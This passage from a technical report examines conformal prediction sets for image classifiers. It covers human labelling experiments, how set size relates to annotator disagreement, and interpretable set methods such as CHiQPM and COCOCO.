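Conformal sets helped people more than the top three labels on every task, even though they contained the right answer slightly less often. On the emotions task, people's accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. But the model's top label was right 67.2% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. The same was true of the names task.

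Cresswell and colleagues then recruited another 50 people for the emotions task and gave them larger sets from the same model, with the same target coverage. The average size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. The researchers hadn't preregistered this comparison and didn't test its significance. The standard errors are 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points, so the *t*-test they used for their main results would give a *p* of about 0.11. With this much variation between people, a study would need roughly 200 participants per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2.2 points.

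Even if the difference is real, it isn't evidence about the model's features. The two conditions differed only in temperature, which was 0.3 for the smaller sets and 1.3 for the larger ones. For sets of a given size, people were about equally accurate in both conditions. The lower temperature produced more sets with just one label, and people were most accurate on those.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two users who help explain why single-label sets matter so much. One is an expert who always recognises the right label if the set contains it, and the other is a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. Suppose coverage is 90% for sets of every size. If all the sets shrink from three labels to two, the expert stays at 90% and the guesser improves from 30% to 45%. If half the sets have one label and half have three, the average is still two,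 but the guesser reaches 60%. Average set size therefore doesn't determine how much the sets help, even for the guesser.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from a preregistered experiment in which 600 people labelled photographs from ImageNet. Participants saw no predictions, the model's first choice, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. On ordinary photographs, participants were less accurate with conformal sets than with the model's top choices. On photographs the researchers had damaged, for instance with heavy blur or artificial snow, conformal sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small.

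These sets were much longer than those in the first experiment. According to the blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024), they averaged about 11 labels for easy ordinary photographs, 30 for hard ones and 61 for hard damaged ones. The top-ten list contained the right label for 97.9% of ordinary photographs, so it was typically shorter and more reliable than the conformal set. It also came with the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues did not match the coverage of the two displays, so their result is compatible with the first experiment. A conformal set is useful when the alternative is a longer list or one that misses the answer more often.

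### Deciding well without understanding why

Accuracy is an incomplete measure even of how well people make decisions. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) imagine a doctor who correctly judges that melanoma is the most likely explanation for a patient's skin condition, which turns out to be psoriasis. Scoring by accuracy counts this reasonable judgement as a mistake. It also doesn't reflect that missing a melanoma may do far more harm than an unnecessary test. The researchers add that a prediction set doesn't show how credible each label is, so there is no single best way to use the set.

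Neither experiment measured whether people understood why the model produced a set, because neither asked them to predict the model's behaviour on a new input, such as the red bus at the start of this report. Participants in the first experiment saw labels and a coverage rate, but nothing about what the model had detected, and they could have improved just by trusting the single-label sets.

### Set size and human disagreement

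A set might still tell people something about the input, namely that it is ambiguous. Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested this on four image datasets for which several people had labelled each picture. They trained eight networks on each dataset and calculated the rank correlation between the size of a picture's prediction set and the number of different labels people had given it. They also compared set size with the entropy of the model's own probabilities. These are the ranges across the eight networks for APS:

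| Dataset | Pictures with more than one human label | Correlation with number of human labels | Correlation with model's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, small photographs | 56.2% | 0.20 to 0.26 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet, satellite images | 97.2% | −0.02 to 0.06 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| FER+, facial expressions | 69.8% | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.88 to 0.94 |
| ImageNet-ReaL, photographs | 15.8% | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.90 to 0.95 |

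Set size correlated strongly with the model's uncertainty but only weakly with people's disagreement. THR did somewhat better on facial expressions, with correlations of up to 0.41, but worse on CIFAR-10H, where they ranged from 0.02 to 0.15. This is partly because THR sets for CIFAR-10H averaged 1.04 labels, so nearly all were the same size and their size could hardly correlate with anything. More generally, *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) warns that set size may miss subtle differences in confidence when there are few classes.

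The number of different labels people give a picture is also a crude measure of ambiguity. A picture that 49 people call a cat and one calls a dog gets the same count as a picture that splits them 25 to 25. Hagos and Lundström therefore repeated the test with the entropy of the human labels on the two datasets that allowed it, and again found mostly weak correlations. People may also choose different labels for a satellite image while agreeing about what it shows, because it can contain both an airport and an airplane.

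The calibration labels can hide ambiguity too. Suppose 60% of experts would call a certain gull a Western Gull and 40% a California Gull. If the calibration set records only the majority label, the prediction sets won't be calibrated to include the California Gull. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), sets calibrated on majority votes covered the true labels of artificial data much less often than intended. The paper proposes Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which accounts for annotators' disagreement during calibration. Hagos and Lundström did not test this method, so their results don't show that every kind of prediction set would track human disagreement poorly.

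*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) points out that when several models all agree on a label that divides people, low confidence can't be used to find the disagreement. A single-label set would make such a picture look like a clear case. This doesn't contradict the labelling experiments, in which people without help did worse on the examples that had larger sets. Those examples were hard for both people and models, but a hard question can still have one right answer.

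### Sets that follow shared features

CHiQPM, an extension of the QPM, explains the sets it predicts. Norrenbrock and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird whose red eye is pale and hard to see. In this model each class has three features. Two of the cowbird's features fire strongly, but the third, which detects the red eye, barely fires. The model predicts a set of black birds that share the first two features. The explanation is that the detected features support this group but are not enough to tell its members apart.

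To build such a set, the model orders each class's features from the most to the least active on the photograph. It then compares every class with its first choice, feature by feature, until the two lists differ. The basic nonconformity score for class *c* is

$$s(x,c)=-(f_1+\dots+f_m)-f_{\text{div}}$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the activations of the features the two lists share before they differ, and $f_{\text{div}}$ is the activation of the class's first feature after that point. Suppose the Bronzed Cowbird's features have activations of 5, 2 and 0.2. The Shiny Cowbird shares the first two, and its own third feature has an activation of 0.1, so its score is −7.1. A crow that shares only the first, followed by a different feature at 0.5, scores −5.5. With a threshold of −7, the set includes the Shiny Cowbird but not the crow.

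The full method also excludes classes that share too few leading features with the first choice, and it makes this requirement as strict as the target coverage allows. Without the requirement, the average set on CUB at 90% coverage would have 6.15 labels instead of 1.73. The table compares CHiQPM's own sets with THR and APS sets from the same model:

| Dataset and target coverage | CHiQPM's own sets | THR | APS |
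|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 88% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 6.30 |
| CUB, 90% | 1.73 | 1.32 | 7.20 |
| CUB, 95% | 9.05 | 2.41 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, 80% | 1.42 | 1.16 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet, 85% | 4.58 | 1.87 | 26.8 |

CHiQPM's sets are nearly as small as THR's at the lower coverage levels, partly because the model's top prediction is correct for 85.3% of CUB photographs and 75.3% of ImageNet ones, so few sets need a second label. At 95% coverage on CUB, its sets are almost four times as large as THR's. THR's sets are smaller at every level in the table, but they have no built-in explanation.

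Norrenbrock and colleagues also measured coherence, the average similarity of the species in a set, based on human annotations of their attributes. CHiQPM's sets were more coherent than the QPM's and than THR or APS sets from the original dense network. When the researchers made more pairs of similar species share four of their five features, the sets became more coherent and, at 92.5% coverage, shrank from 6.3 labels to 2.9. Adding still more such pairs risks forcing species to share features that don't fit both, which would reduce accuracy.

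A concept bottleneck's prediction sets can be explained in a similar way. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) give each class a list of concepts that should be present or absent. Their nonconformity score is the distance between that list and the predicted concept scores. The distance is a sum with one term per concept, so a user can see which concepts brought a label close to exclusion. In one example, the distance is 1.4, of which 0.5 comes from a single concept that should have been absent.

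In both designs, the explanation is only as good as the features behind it. If CHiQPM's "black bird" feature also responds to dark backgrounds, the set will still follow the hierarchy, but the explanation given to the user will be wrong.

### Sets of concepts

Conformal prediction can also produce sets of concepts. In *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that predict concepts before labels. They calibrated how far the predicted concept scores tend to be from the true concepts. They then included a label in the label set if the network would predict it from some concept scores within that distance of the predicted ones. This carried uncertainty about the concepts over to the labels, whereas earlier methods had treated the two separately or covered only one. They also extended the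 method to networks without labelled concepts.

On CIFAR-100 images sorted into 20 broad groups, with a target miss rate of 10%, the concept sets missed 9.1% of the true concepts. The label sets averaged 1.03 labels, compared with 1.15 for ordinary conformal prediction. The reported "label coverage", 84.7% compared with 80.5%, counts only sets that contain the right label and nothing else. A two-label set that includes the right label therefore counts as a failure, though it would count as a success under the usual definition of coverage.

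Even if a label set and a concept set both have the right coverage, they can contradict each other. Suppose a model sees images of a 3 and a 5 and has to give their sum, so the concepts are the two digits and the label is the total. The concept set contains the pairs (3, 5) and (2, 5), and the label set contains 8 and 11. Each set includes the truth, but neither pair adds up to 11, and 2 + 5 = 7 is missing from the label set. Either set may also miss the truth. The concept set could contain only (3, 5) and the label set only 9, and a user couldn't reconcile them.

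In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) address this for models that apply fixed logical rules to predicted concepts. Their method, COCOCO, removes concept combinations that don't lead to any label in the label set, and labels that no combination in the concept set leads to. This leaves (3, 5) and 8 in the first example and empties both sets in the second. One pass always makes the sets consistent.

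Making the concept and label sets consistent can reduce coverage. If the label set misses the true label, the revision also deletes the true concepts. When the rules are correct, the revision keeps the true concepts and label if both were in the original sets, so two sets with 90% coverage each guarantee only 80% coverage afterward. The next table compares COCOCO with an earlier method that revises only the labels. In the table, consistency is the share of concept combinations that agree with the label set, and size is the number of combinations.

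| Dataset | Consistency, before → after | Concept set size, before → after | Concept coverage, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.55 → 1.00 | 5.30 → 2.90 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.78 → 1.00 | 75.1 → 53.5 | 0.90 → 0.83 |
| Objects and their attributes | 0.94 → 1.00 | 6.33 → 5.85 | 0.92 → 0.84 |
| Sums of digits | 0.12 → 1.00 | 100 → 12.1 | 1.00 → 0.90 |

Coverage fell along with size, so we can't credit the whole reduction in size to the logical rules. Recalibrating the earlier method to the same coverage would make the comparison fairer.

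The last row also shows that a concept set can shrink even when the network gets no better at predicting the concepts. The model had learned the sums without labelled digits, and its top prediction was correct for 72% of the sums but only 13% of the digit pairs. Before the revision, the concept set contained all 100 possible pairs. The revised set lists every pair that adds up to a label in the label set, so the reduction comes entirely from the predicted sum and the rules of arithmetic.

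Consistency also doesn't show that a model has learned the right concepts. A network that always reads 3 as 2 and 5 as 6 would still get 8 for our example of 3 + 5, and its concepts would agree with its label because 2 + 6 is also 8. Bortolotti and colleagues call such errors reasoning shortcuts. Only concept coverage, which requires labelled concepts, can detect them.

### What an experiment would have to show

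Researchers would have to ask people about the model, rather than the right label, to test whether set size measures interpretability. A participant could see a photograph of a bird, the prediction set and the features behind it, then predict how the set would change if the bird's eye were red instead of pale. Researchers would compare that prediction with the model's output on the edited photograph. People could score well even when the model is wrong about the bird, so the task would measure their understanding of the model separately from labelling accuracy. A control group that saw the sets without the features would show whether the features helped.

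The experiment would also need to vary set size and features separately. One comparison would use the same features at two temperatures. If people predicted the model's behavior better with the smaller sets, the benefit would come from shorter lists rather than better concepts. Another would compare a QPM, its MonoQPM and a randomly split version, with temperatures chosen to give all three the same average set size at the same coverage. If people predicted MonoQPM's behavior best, its concepts would be easier to understand in a way that set size does not measure.

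One such result would not be enough to call set size a measure. Across many representations with similar accuracy and equal coverage, people would have to predict a representation's behaviour better when its sets are smaller. The relationship would also have to hold for new representations and for people with different vocabularies, such as ornithologists and beginners.
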